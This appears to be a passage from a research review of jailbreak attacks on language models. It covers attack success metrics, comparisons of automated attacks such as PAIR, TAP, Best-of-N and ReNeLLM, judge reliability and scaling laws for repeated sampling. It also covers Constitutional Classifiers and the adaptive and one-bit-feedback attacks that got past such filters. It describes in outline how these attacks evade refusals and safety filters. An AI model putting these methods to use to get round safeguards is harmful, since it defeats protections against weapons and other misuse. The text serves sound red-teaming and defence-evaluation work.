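He et al. report ASR@B, the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within B target calls, and the average number of target calls, counting each failure as the full budget. Suppose an attack with a budget of 100 succeeds on one request at call 2 and on another at call 10, and fails on a third. Its ASR@100 is 67%, its ASR@5 is 33%, and its average is (2 + 10 + 100) / 3, or about 37 calls.

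*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that some studies use the same name for a different figure, the average success rate of a single attempt. An attack that succeeds on one of its ten attempts at each request would score 10% by that measure and 100% by ASR@10.

The main test used 200 requests from HarmBench, five target models and a budget of 100 calls. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was the attacker, and Llama Guard 4 was the judge. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP had a higher success rate than BoN after 5 calls (60.5% vs. 43.5%) but a lower one after 100 (91.5% vs. 96.0%).

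TAP's early lead of 34 requests is too large to be due to chance, but BoN's final lead of nine could be. The reversal is more convincing on JailbreakBench, the second set of requests, where it appears in the average over all five models. TAP led by 36.4% to 27.2% after 5 calls, the two tied after 30, and BoN led by 78.6% to 71.6% after 100.

These are the HarmBench results for all eleven attacks. For the templates, the number of calls is the most that the set can use.

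| Attack | Average success, five models | Target calls | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 98.7% | 3.9 on average | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| CodeAttack | 90.7% | at most 8 | 89.0% | 83.5% |
| CipherChat | 88.5% | at most 5 | 96.0% | 76.5% |
| BoN | 81.3% | 42.5 on average | 54.5% | 71.0% |
| TAP | 70.3% | 40.3 on average | 85.0% | 22.5% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 65.9% | 48.8 on average | 63.0% | 0.0% |
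| AutoDAN-Turbo | 61.7% | 51.2 on average | 72.5% | 16.0% |
| PAIR | 60.8% | 47.8 on average | 78.5% | 30.5% |
| GPTFuzzer | 43.7% | 62.4 on average | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| AutoDAN | 27.7% | 80.4 on average | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| DeepInception | 24.1% | at most 8 | 34.0% | 0.0% |

Two sets of old templates, which involve no search, beat every other attack except ReNeLLM. A query limit tight enough to stop PAIR or TAP would therefore do little against someone with a good template.

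Results differ greatly between targets, which the averages don't show. TAP did much better than BoN on GPT-4o and much worse on gpt-oss-120b. He et al. suggest that AutoDAN-Turbo struggled on the gpt-oss models because their refusals are so uniform, and the same may hold for TAP and PAIR. If all refusals are worded alike, their text gives the attacker model little more information than one-bit feedback would. BoN is unaffected because it doesn't use the refusal text.

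Some of the lower figures may understate the attacks. He and colleagues appear to have run PAIR as a single conversation of up to 100 attempts, and its inventors saw it get stuck in long runs like this. Rainbow Teaming's 0% on gpt-oss-120b is also odd, since it reached 47% on the same model with the JailbreakBench requests.

The attacker model also matters. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B raised AutoDAN's average on HarmBench from 27.7% to 49.0%, though most attacks changed by about 5 points or less. Both are small models, and a stronger one might help PAIR and TAP more than it helps ReNeLLM, which has little room to improve. But a bigger attacker model isn't always better. In the original PAIR experiments, GPT-3.5 did worse as the attacker than Vicuna-13B, perhaps because its own safety training interfered.

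### Trading target calls for attacker calls

ReNeLLM needs few target calls partly because it screens each prompt before sending it to the target. After every rewrite, a separate model checks whether the prompt still looks harmful. If it doesn't, ReNeLLM treats the request's meaning as lost and rewrites the prompt again, so it may call the attacker model several times before each target call.

He and colleagues measured this trade by finding the smallest target-call budget at which each attack reached a given success rate. On Llama-3.1-8B with the JailbreakBench requests, they found:

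| Attack | Budget for 60% success | Average attacker calls | Budget for 90% success | Average attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | |

They conclude that no attack of this kind is efficient in both attacker calls and target calls. The table supports this, but target calls matter far more to a real attacker. PAIR makes one attacker call for each target call and averaged about seven of each per request, at 60% success. ReNeLLM made about six fewer target calls and about ten more attacker calls. Most attackers would accept that exchange, because they can run a 7-billion-parameter model at little cost and without a provider watching.

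An attack can also use fewer target calls with almost no increase in attacker calls. On Llama-3.1-70B, with Mistral-7B as the attacker model and the HarmBench requests, ReNeLLM reached a 60% success rate with one target call and 3.83 attacker calls. PAIR needed a budget of seven target calls and averaged 3.79 attacker calls. These counts exclude calls to the model that checks ReNeLLM's rewrites, so its total is somewhat higher.

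### Twenty calls on newer closed models

In the second part of the study, He and colleagues built their own attack, ReCode, which combines one rewrite by an attacker model with automatic text changes that take little compute. They compared it with four earlier attacks on 100 JailbreakBench requests, with a budget of 20 calls and GPT-4o as the judge.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
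|---|---|---|---|
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| BoN | 7% | 2% | 12% |

The older attacks did far worse on these three models than on the first five. On the same requests, ReNeLLM's average fell from 92.4% after 10 calls to 35.3% even after 20 calls, and CodeAttack's fell from 91.2% to about 18%. Part of the difference comes from the change of judge, but a fall this large suggests that the newer models resist well-known attacks much better.

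ReCode shows how quickly a new combination can undo that progress. It averaged 7.2 calls per request on GPT-5, 7.5 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14.3 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, including failures. Its designers chose its parts after seeing which attacks did well in their own comparison, including on JailbreakBench, so the results may somewhat overstate its lead over the older attacks. But its 35-point lead on GPT-5 is too large for that to explain all of it.

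Claude's result depended on filtering as well as refusals. The service blocked 40.4% of ReCode's calls. When He and colleagues removed one part of the attack, the share of blocked calls fell to 15.1% and the success rate rose from 46% to 57%. So 46% understates what the paper's techniques could achieve on that model in 20 calls.

All three companies have released newer models since, and the study doesn't cover them.

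### How much depends on the judge

The two halves of the study are hard to compare because the judge changed midway. Llama Guard 4 was the judge for the first set of results, and GPT-4o was the judge for the second, using a 5-point scale on which only a 5 counted as a success.

The two gpt-oss models appear in both halves, so they allow a rough comparison. CodeAttack sends the same eight templates at temperature 0, so the replies should have been nearly identical in both halves. Its success rate on gpt-oss-120b was 82% with Llama Guard 4 as the judge and 76% with GPT-4o. TAP's success rate on gpt-oss-20b was instead higher with GPT-4o, at 60% in only 20 calls, compared with 56% in 100 calls with Llama Guard 4. Random variation between runs may explain some of this, but GPT-4o probably also accepted some of TAP's answers that Llama Guard 4 would have rejected.

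Other judges differ far more. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of those it flagged were harmless. Three chat models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65%. In a set containing 100 harmful responses, the classifier would flag about 117 responses as successful attacks, and the weakest chat model about 7.

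PAIR's results on GPT-4 show the same problem. Chao and colleagues chose the original Llama Guard as their judge because it rarely labeled harmless replies as harmful, although it missed 47% of the jailbreaks in their own test. They reported a 48% success rate for PAIR, while JailbreakBench, with Llama-3-70B as the judge, reported 34% on the same version of GPT-4 and the same 100 requests. The judge may not have been the only difference.

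The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites an example from the random-search study of Andriushchenko and colleagues. With a phrase-matching rule as the judge, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

A judge's false alarms add up over many attempts, as they do with restarts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 5% of requests after 5 calls and on 63% after 100. This could explain part of BoN's lead over TAP late in the query budget.

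*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found the effect in practice. People checked 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) BoN benefited from false alarms more than most attacks. But some of its runs made up to 10,000 attempts per request, so false alarms should inflate its results less after 100 calls.

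The paper's main claim, that judges do little better than a coin flip, needs a similar qualification because the sample contains only responses that one judge had already flagged. It leaves out plain refusals, which are the majority in most experiments and which judges usually get right.

### Success and harmfulness

A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how useful the answer would be to an attacker. He and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o give each attack a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, based on whether the model refused and on how specific and convincing the answer was. For each request, the score comes from the first successful reply, or from the last reply if none succeeded.

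| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCode | 0.781 | 0.743 | 0.463 |
| TAP | 0.514 | 0.184 | 0.584 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.294 | 0.514 | 0.179 |
| CodeAttack | 0.207 | 0.014 | 0.086 |
| BoN | 0.051 | 0.057 | 0.252 |

ReCode's scores are close to its success rates, so most of its successes seem to be substantial answers. CodeAttack had an 11% success rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its 11 successful replies seem to contain almost nothing useful. They would average only 0.13 even if all its failures scored zero.

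The discrepancy is reversed on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where TAP scored 0.584 but succeeded on only 43% of requests. Its successes can account for at most 0.43 of that score, so the rest must come from replies that counted as failures, which average at least 0.27. The rule that only a 5 counts as a success probably excluded many partly harmful answers. Measured by score, TAP did more damage on Claude than ReCode, even though it succeeded slightly less often.

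### Conversations and human effort

All eleven attacks use single-turn prompts. A real attacker can hold a conversation and move gradually towards the harmful request. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, successful attacks took 4 to 5 turns on average. Each turn is a target call, so a successful conversation could fit within a budget of 20, although failed conversations would also use up calls.

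Judging is another difficulty there because the judge also guides the attacker during the conversation. Three candidate judges had F1 scores, which account for both false alarms and missed cases, of 86%, 66% and 62%. The study estimates that judge errors shift its success rates by only about 2.5 percentage points. At its reported error rates of 12% false positives and 15% false negatives, that holds only if the true success rate is between about 35% and 54%.

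CodeAttack's count of eight calls, like the count for the random-search template, excludes the human work of finding its templates. An attacker who copies published templates avoids that work, but it is needed again when a provider trains its next model to refuse them, as the results on Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest may have happened.

### Choosing among known attacks

An attacker with a large collection of published jailbreaks has to find out which ones work on a particular model. Trying all 70 jailbreaks in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* on each of its 9,036 practice requests would take about 630,000 calls. The bandit algorithms described earlier need only 9,036 calls because they try one jailbreak per request, increasingly choosing those that have succeeded.

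The attacker can then use what the algorithm has learned on new requests. With five tries per request, the best average success rate over 15 open models was 97%. That figure overstates what the jailbreaks added, because the models answered 44% of the requests without one. The results on gpt-oss-20b are more informative. One algorithm succeeded on 49% of requests with a single try, while a jailbreak that was among the best on other models succeeded on only 6%.

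Even 9,036 calls would be a lot to send to a closed service, but an attacker can practice on a different model first. Choices learned on Gemma 3 12B succeeded 87% of the time on the larger Gemma 3 27B, 2 percentage points less than choices learned on the larger model itself. In a small trial on Grok, a closed model, choices learned on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 21% of the time, though that rate varied considerably with the model's settings and the time of day.

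*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) also saves calls by using an open model, in this case to estimate which words in a prompt provoke a refusal. The attack then rewrites only those parts. It relies on the fact that different models tend to refuse the same prompts, with rank correlations often close to 0.90. With 25 queries per request, it succeeded on 84% of requests on GPT-4o and 94% on GPT-3.5. ReNeLLM's rate on GPT-4o was higher, at 98.5%, but the two studies set up their tests differently. Neither result is much of a guide to newer models, since ReNeLLM's rate on GPT-5 was only 31%.

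## Repeated sampling and forecasts from small budgets

Best-of-N (BoN), which ranked fourth on average among the eleven attacks above, makes each attempt independently of the ones before it. This simplifies the mathematics, so a tester who has made 100 attempts at each request might be able to predict what an attacker would achieve with 1,000 or 10,000.

### Ten thousand tries per request

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack, which randomly scrambles letters, switches capitals and adds stray characters while keeping the request readable. The researchers tested 159 requests from HarmBench, allowing up to 10,000 calls to the target model for each. They used GPT-4o as the judge and checked every apparent success by hand.

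BoN succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-4o within 100 tries and 89% within 10,000. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded on 41% and 78%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most resistant, at 50% after 10,000 tries. These models are now old, and BoN did far worse on newer ones in the comparison by He and colleagues, with 7% on GPT-5 within 20 tries. The 2024 results are still useful for showing how success grows with the number of tries.

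After 500 tries, randomly changing the request gave success rates 3.5 to 22 times as high as resending it unchanged. But no particular change seems to explain the success. When Hughes and colleagues sent text prompts that had worked once again, without altering them, they succeeded only about 30% of the time.

Across many models, the success rate after N tries roughly followed

−ln(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

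where a and b are constants fitted to each model. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −ln(0.41) is 0.89 and −ln(0.78) is 0.25, so a hundred times as many tries cut the left-hand side by a factor of 3.6, which makes b about 0.28. A curve through those two points gives 62% at 1,000 tries and 88% at 100,000. When success is close to 100%, the left-hand side nearly equals the share of requests that still fail, so the law says that this share falls as a power of N.

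### Why the average climbs slowly

A single request behaves quite differently. If each try has the same independent chance p of success, then

chance of at least one success in N tries = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For a single request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, much faster than a power law. The average success rate grows slowly because it combines requests of very different difficulty, as in the case of three imaginary requests.

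| Chance per try | 1 try | 100 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| Average | 17% | 55% | 88% |

Each request gives way quickly once N is large enough for it, but by then only harder ones remain.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found this pattern in the BoN data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). They also proved that the failure share falls as a power law, N^(−b), if the density of single-try success probabilities p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, and, under mild conditions, only if it is. This means there must be enough nearly unbreakable requests, in the right proportions.

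Llama 3 8B is an exception, because the attack success rate against it rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request succeeded within the budget, so the tail of very hard requests that a power law requires was missing.

They suspect that the tail comes partly from people building benchmarks with problems of varied difficulty. If so, b depends on the list of requests as much as on the model, and a value measured on HarmBench may not hold for another list.

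### The Beta model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume a specific shape for the spread. In their model, the single-try chances follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

and whose mean is α/(α + β). The smaller α is, the more the requests pile up near zero.

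The share of requests that still fail after N tries is the average of (1 − p)^N. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only changes its second exponent, from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the integral has the same form as before and the answer is exact:

failure share = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large N, the second bracket approaches N^(−α), which leaves

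failure share ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

This is a power law with exponent α. The next table compares three sets of requests, each with an average single-try success rate of 10%.

| Tries | All requests alike | α = 0.5, β = 4.5 | α = 0.2, β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 34% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 79.8% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 93.5% | 73% |

One try per request would not distinguish these sets, but after 1,000 tries the attack has succeeded on every request in the first set and has still failed on more than a quarter of those in the third.

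The model also gives the chance that the next try succeeds on a request that has already failed N times, which is α/(α + β + N). In the middle column this is 10% at the start, 0.5% after 100 failures and 0.05% after 1,000. The requests themselves haven't become harder. The easy ones have dropped out. (At one point Feng and colleagues write that a small α makes success rise rapidly with more tries, but their formula gives the opposite.)

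### From 100 tries to 1,000

To make a forecast, a tester makes n tries at every request, counts the successes on each, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The version that worked best in most cases then starts from the failure share observed at n and scales it:

failure share at N ≈ failure share at n × (n/N)^α

In the middle column above, 20.2% of requests still fail after 100 tries. Multiplying that by the square root of 0.1 gives a forecast failure rate of 6.4%, or 93.6% success. The exact success rate is 93.5%.

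Feng and colleagues tested forecasts from small budgets on HarmBench with three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. From 100 tries per request, the forecasts of ASR@1000 were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve errors the paper lists average 1.66. For 159 requests, the tester makes 15,900 calls to the target model instead of 159,000.

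The simpler method is a weak baseline. It puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a request with no successes in 100 tries is given a zero chance of success however large N becomes. Easy cases also lower the average error. In six of the twelve combinations, the true success rate at 1,000 tries was above 95%, which leaves little room for error. In the other six, the mean error was about 2.5 points, and the worst forecast was 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. That forecast is still useful, though it overstates the share of requests that fail all 1,000 tries by about half.

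Accuracy depends on the number of requests as well as the number of tries. The mean error rose to 2.1 points with 80 requests instead of 159, and to 2.9 with 40.

### Is it a power law at all?

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that it isn't. Biroli attacked small open models with 400 requests from AdvBench, mostly by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires access to the weights. A separate check with character changes gave the same general structure. On two Qwen models, the attack ran to 10,000 tries per request.

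If the failure share followed a power law, the exponent measured at each N would settle at a constant. The Beta model predicts that the exponent rises and then levels off at α. In Biroli's data, it rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries, with no sign of levelling off.

Biroli proposes instead that the logarithm of the chance of success on a single try follows a bell curve across requests. This makes extremely hard requests rarer than under the Beta model, so the failure share falls ever more steeply as tries increase. Biroli's model, fitted to 100 versions of each request, predicted the failure share at up to 10,000 tries to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta model was off by a factor of 1.7 on one Qwen model and nearly 2 on the other.

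This supports the bell curve as a description, but it isn't a forecast from a small budget, because the fit used 30,000 target calls per request (300 replies for each of 100 versions), three times as many as the attack it was predicting. The main judge was also poor. A human audit found that only 14% of the replies it had flagged on the smaller Qwen model were harmful. When Biroli repeated the analysis with stricter labels, the bell curve still did better than the Beta model.

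The earlier forecasts give some independent support. Of the twelve forecasts by Feng and colleagues, nine were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Hughes and colleagues used their power law to predict results at 10,000 tries from the first 1,000. Their average error was 4.6 points across text, images and audio, and their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break. An exponent that keeps rising would produce such underestimates. Testers who rely on a power law should therefore expect it to understate the risk somewhat.

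A second disagreement concerns what happens at very large N. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that an optimized suffix can change the law itself. Without the suffix, the failure share falls as a power of N. With it, on a weak model such as Llama-3.2-3B, the share also shrinks by a constant factor with each try:

failure share ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

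They explain the extra factor by proposing that, under a strong enough attack, even the safest request has some fixed minimum chance of producing a harmful reply. The power law still held under attack on a stronger OpenAI model.

Biroli attributes such a change to the size of the dataset. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once the attack has succeeded on the others, the average failure rate depends only on that one and falls exponentially as N grows. The three-request table above shows this at 10,000 tries, where only the last row still affects the average. When Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests, the change came later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

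Biroli's explanation seems simpler because it could also account for the effect of the suffix. If a suffix makes every request easier, it takes fewer attempts to reach the point where only the hardest is left. But Biroli didn't test optimized suffixes, so the kind of minimum chance that Halder and colleagues describe remains possible. Repeating Halder and colleagues' experiment with a much longer list would help settle the question.

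A judge's false alarms can produce the same exponential fall, because they give every request a minimum chance of an apparent success.

### When a repeat isn't a new try

All these formulas assume that the tries on a request are independent. Suppose 10% of the altered versions of a request always work and the rest never do. An attacker who sends 100 different versions will almost certainly succeed, but one who picks a single version and sends it 100 times has a 10% chance, the same as with one try. Real models fall between these extremes, but Hughes and colleagues found that at temperature 0 a given version tended to work either nearly always or nearly never.

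Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this problem in their own experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth*. One of their attacks used a fixed prompt for each request, and the target ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The 100 recorded tries were therefore one try repeated, apart from small numerical differences in how the server processed them. Each reply looked normal, so reading the replies would not have exposed the mistake. They raised the temperature to 1 and reran all the experiments.

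As a simple check, they recommend dividing the number of distinct replies to a request by the number of tries. After the correction, the median ratio in their main experiments was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a mistake, because a filter that blocks every try returns the same notice each time.

Sampling at temperature 1 doesn't help against a filter that reads only the prompt. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues sent 100 copies of a fixed prompt for each of 100 requests through Llama Guard 3, the filter blocked every copy for 86 requests, passed every copy for 10, and gave mixed results for four. The Beta model would forecast further successes from results like these, even if the 86 blocked prompts could never pass as written.

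Adaptive attacks such as PAIR, TAP and GCG fall outside these formulas for a different reason: their chance of success changes during the search.

### What a tester can infer

With about 100 independent tries on each of 100 or more requests, a tester can reasonably forecast the success rate at 1,000 tries to within a few percentage points. The tester should keep sampling each request after the first success, even though an attacker would stop there, because the forecast is fitted to how often the attack succeeds on each request.

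Forecasts are much less reliable when they rest on twenty tries with few successes. Under the Beta model, BoN's 7% success rate on GPT-5 is compatible with about 33% success at 1,000 tries if α is 0.1, and about 79% if α is 1. Seven broken requests out of 100 are too few to tell which forecast is closer to the truth.

Forecasts of a success rate are also more reliable than forecasts of the number of tries needed to reach it. In the example with α = 0.5, reaching 95% takes about 1,600 tries. If the tester had estimated α as 0.4 from the same 79.8% at 100 tries, the forecast would have been about 3,300. Feng and colleagues were more accurate in the three cases they present, predicting 466, 382 and 197 tries when the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. But they had 200 tries per request, so they extrapolated by a factor of less than three. How long the tries would take depends on the provider's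 rate limits.

We can infer little from this about a particular request. If 100 attempts at a request have failed, the chance that a single try succeeds could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 1,000 tries would almost certainly produce a success. The chance could also be one in a billion. A developer who worries most about a few very dangerous requests has to use the budget to test those, because an average over 159 other requests can't be used to estimate their risk.

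A forecast also applies only to the attack that produced the data. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BoN needed about 6,000 tries to reach a 74% success rate, but only 274 when Hughes and colleagues put many examples of compliance before each request.

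## Attacks on a filtered model: Constitutional Classifiers and one-bit feedback

Most of the attacks so far only had to overcome a model's own refusals. When a provider adds safeguard classifiers, or filters, the attacker has to get past those too, with the same input. If one filter checks the prompt and another checks the reply, then

P(success) = P(prompt passes) × P(model complies | prompt passes) × P(reply passes | model complies)

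A prompt with a 20% chance at each stage succeeds 0.8% of the time, or about once in 125 tries.

Disguising a request may get it past a filter, but it can also make the answer worse, because the model has to work through the disguise while it answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by applying two kinds of disguise to difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one kind and 32.3% with the other. The last score is little better than guessing among the four options, which would give 25%.

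Filters also reduce the feedback an attacker gets. When a filter blocks a prompt, attacks such as PAIR and TAP have no reply to use in refining it. The block notice carries at most one bit of information, and usually much less, because an attacker who expects a block learns little from getting one. If one attempt in 10,000 gets through, learning whether an attempt was blocked provides at most about 0.0015 bit on average.

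### Checking the prompt and the reply

Anthropic published its first system of this kind in January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) named it after its "constitution", a list of written rules about which content to allow. In the example from Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to write many harmless and harmful examples. The developers translate some of these, rewrite others in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the results. When a new kind of attack appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

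The input classifier checks the prompt, and the output classifier checks the reply as the model generates it. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the full reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the reply is cut off.

This lets users see an answer as it appears, but an attacker also keeps any text shown before the stop and so gets more than one bit from a blocked reply. In an early test, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. One report that looked like a universal jailbreak depended on this error.

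Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. They reason that a non-expert trying to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is of limited use.

In the first test of a prototype, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The reward was up to $15,000. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

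A later version of Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

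Anthropic points out that the test made the attack easier in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although a real provider could update them after spotting an attack.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the earlier bounty had counted only universal jailbreaks, since partial ones can also reveal worrying gaps. Partial successes seem to have been common in the public test. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, the same as its total number of participants, so Anthropic probably counted only people who had passed at least one question.

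How much a partial success matters depends on the harm. Sharma and colleagues' reasoning is convincing for a weapon that takes many difficult steps to build, but less so for a cyberattack, where one working piece of code may be enough.

### Reading the whole exchange

The first design's output classifier read the reply without the prompt, so it could miss replies that look harmless alone but are harmful to someone who knows what the prompt asked. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the reply as the model generates it. The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair.

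To reduce compute, a first-stage classifier about a third the size of the second-stage one screens each exchange. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because flagged exchanges are sent to the second stage rather than refused. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

The final version, published in January 2026, replaces the first stage with a linear probe. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

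score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

A high probe score suggests harmful content. The model already computes the activations the probe uses, so the probe adds almost no computation. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model, it would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system decides using a weighted average of their scores. This works better than combining two separate classifiers because the probe's mistakes tend to differ from the second classifier's. An attacker therefore has to fool the second classifier, which reads the text, and also avoid producing suspicious activations in the target model.

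Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version. They call a jailbreak high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | Attack attempts | High-risk jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
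| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Two-stage system with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The paper reports a 40-fold saving in computation for the final system over the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the saving is about 29-fold. If the older pair added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model, as in the 2025 paper, the new system would add less than 1%.

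The final system refuses 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Only one jailbreak counted as high-risk, but that count is too small to show that the final system is safer than the one before it. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one high-risk jailbreak or none about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, the chance would be about 12%.

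There is somewhat better evidence that it helps to have the classifier read the whole exchange. The three newer systems together had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. But the models they guarded also differed, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through.

Paid volunteers may also miss jailbreaks that specialists can find. None of the volunteers found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts working outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

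### Attacks designed for the defence

The 4.4% success rate of the 2025 system came from a fixed set of prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows that such tests can greatly underestimate attackers' success. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

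They used four kinds of attack, with different access and budgets:

- **Gradients.** The attacker has the weights and runs GCG. Nasr and colleagues used this on one jailbreak defence, a protective system prompt, and succeeded 96% of the time.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model reads the defended system's output, receives a score and tries again. Each target gets 32 sessions of five tries, or 160 tries in all, and the attacker model also trains on the scores. It succeeded 98% of the time against the same protective prompt and 100% against Circuit Breakers, a form of safety training.
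- **Search.** A language model rewrites earlier attempts, guided by scores and comments from a second model. Against filters, the attacker also sees the filter's confidence score.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the target's reasoning and actions as it worked.

The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four defences that were filters, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every case.

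These results don't show that an attacker with one-bit feedback would do as well. An attacker who sees a confidence score can tell whether a change helped even when the filter blocks both versions, much as one who sees logprobs can with a model that keeps refusing. Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on computation, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take.

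The filters were also tested on a harder task than Anthropic's were. All four tests involved prompt injection, and a malicious instruction to delete a file can look like an ordinary office request. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are easier to recognise, at least once they appear in the reply. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### What success with one bit cost

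In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological-misuse filters using only the information that a request was or wasn't blocked. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, give these results:

| Filter | Date of attack | Queries | Cost | Average score | Best score in 50 queries |
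|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 November 2025 | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| The same, with extra prompting for fuller answers | | | | 68% | 80.4% |
| OpenAI's, on GPT-5 | 6–7 November 2025 | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

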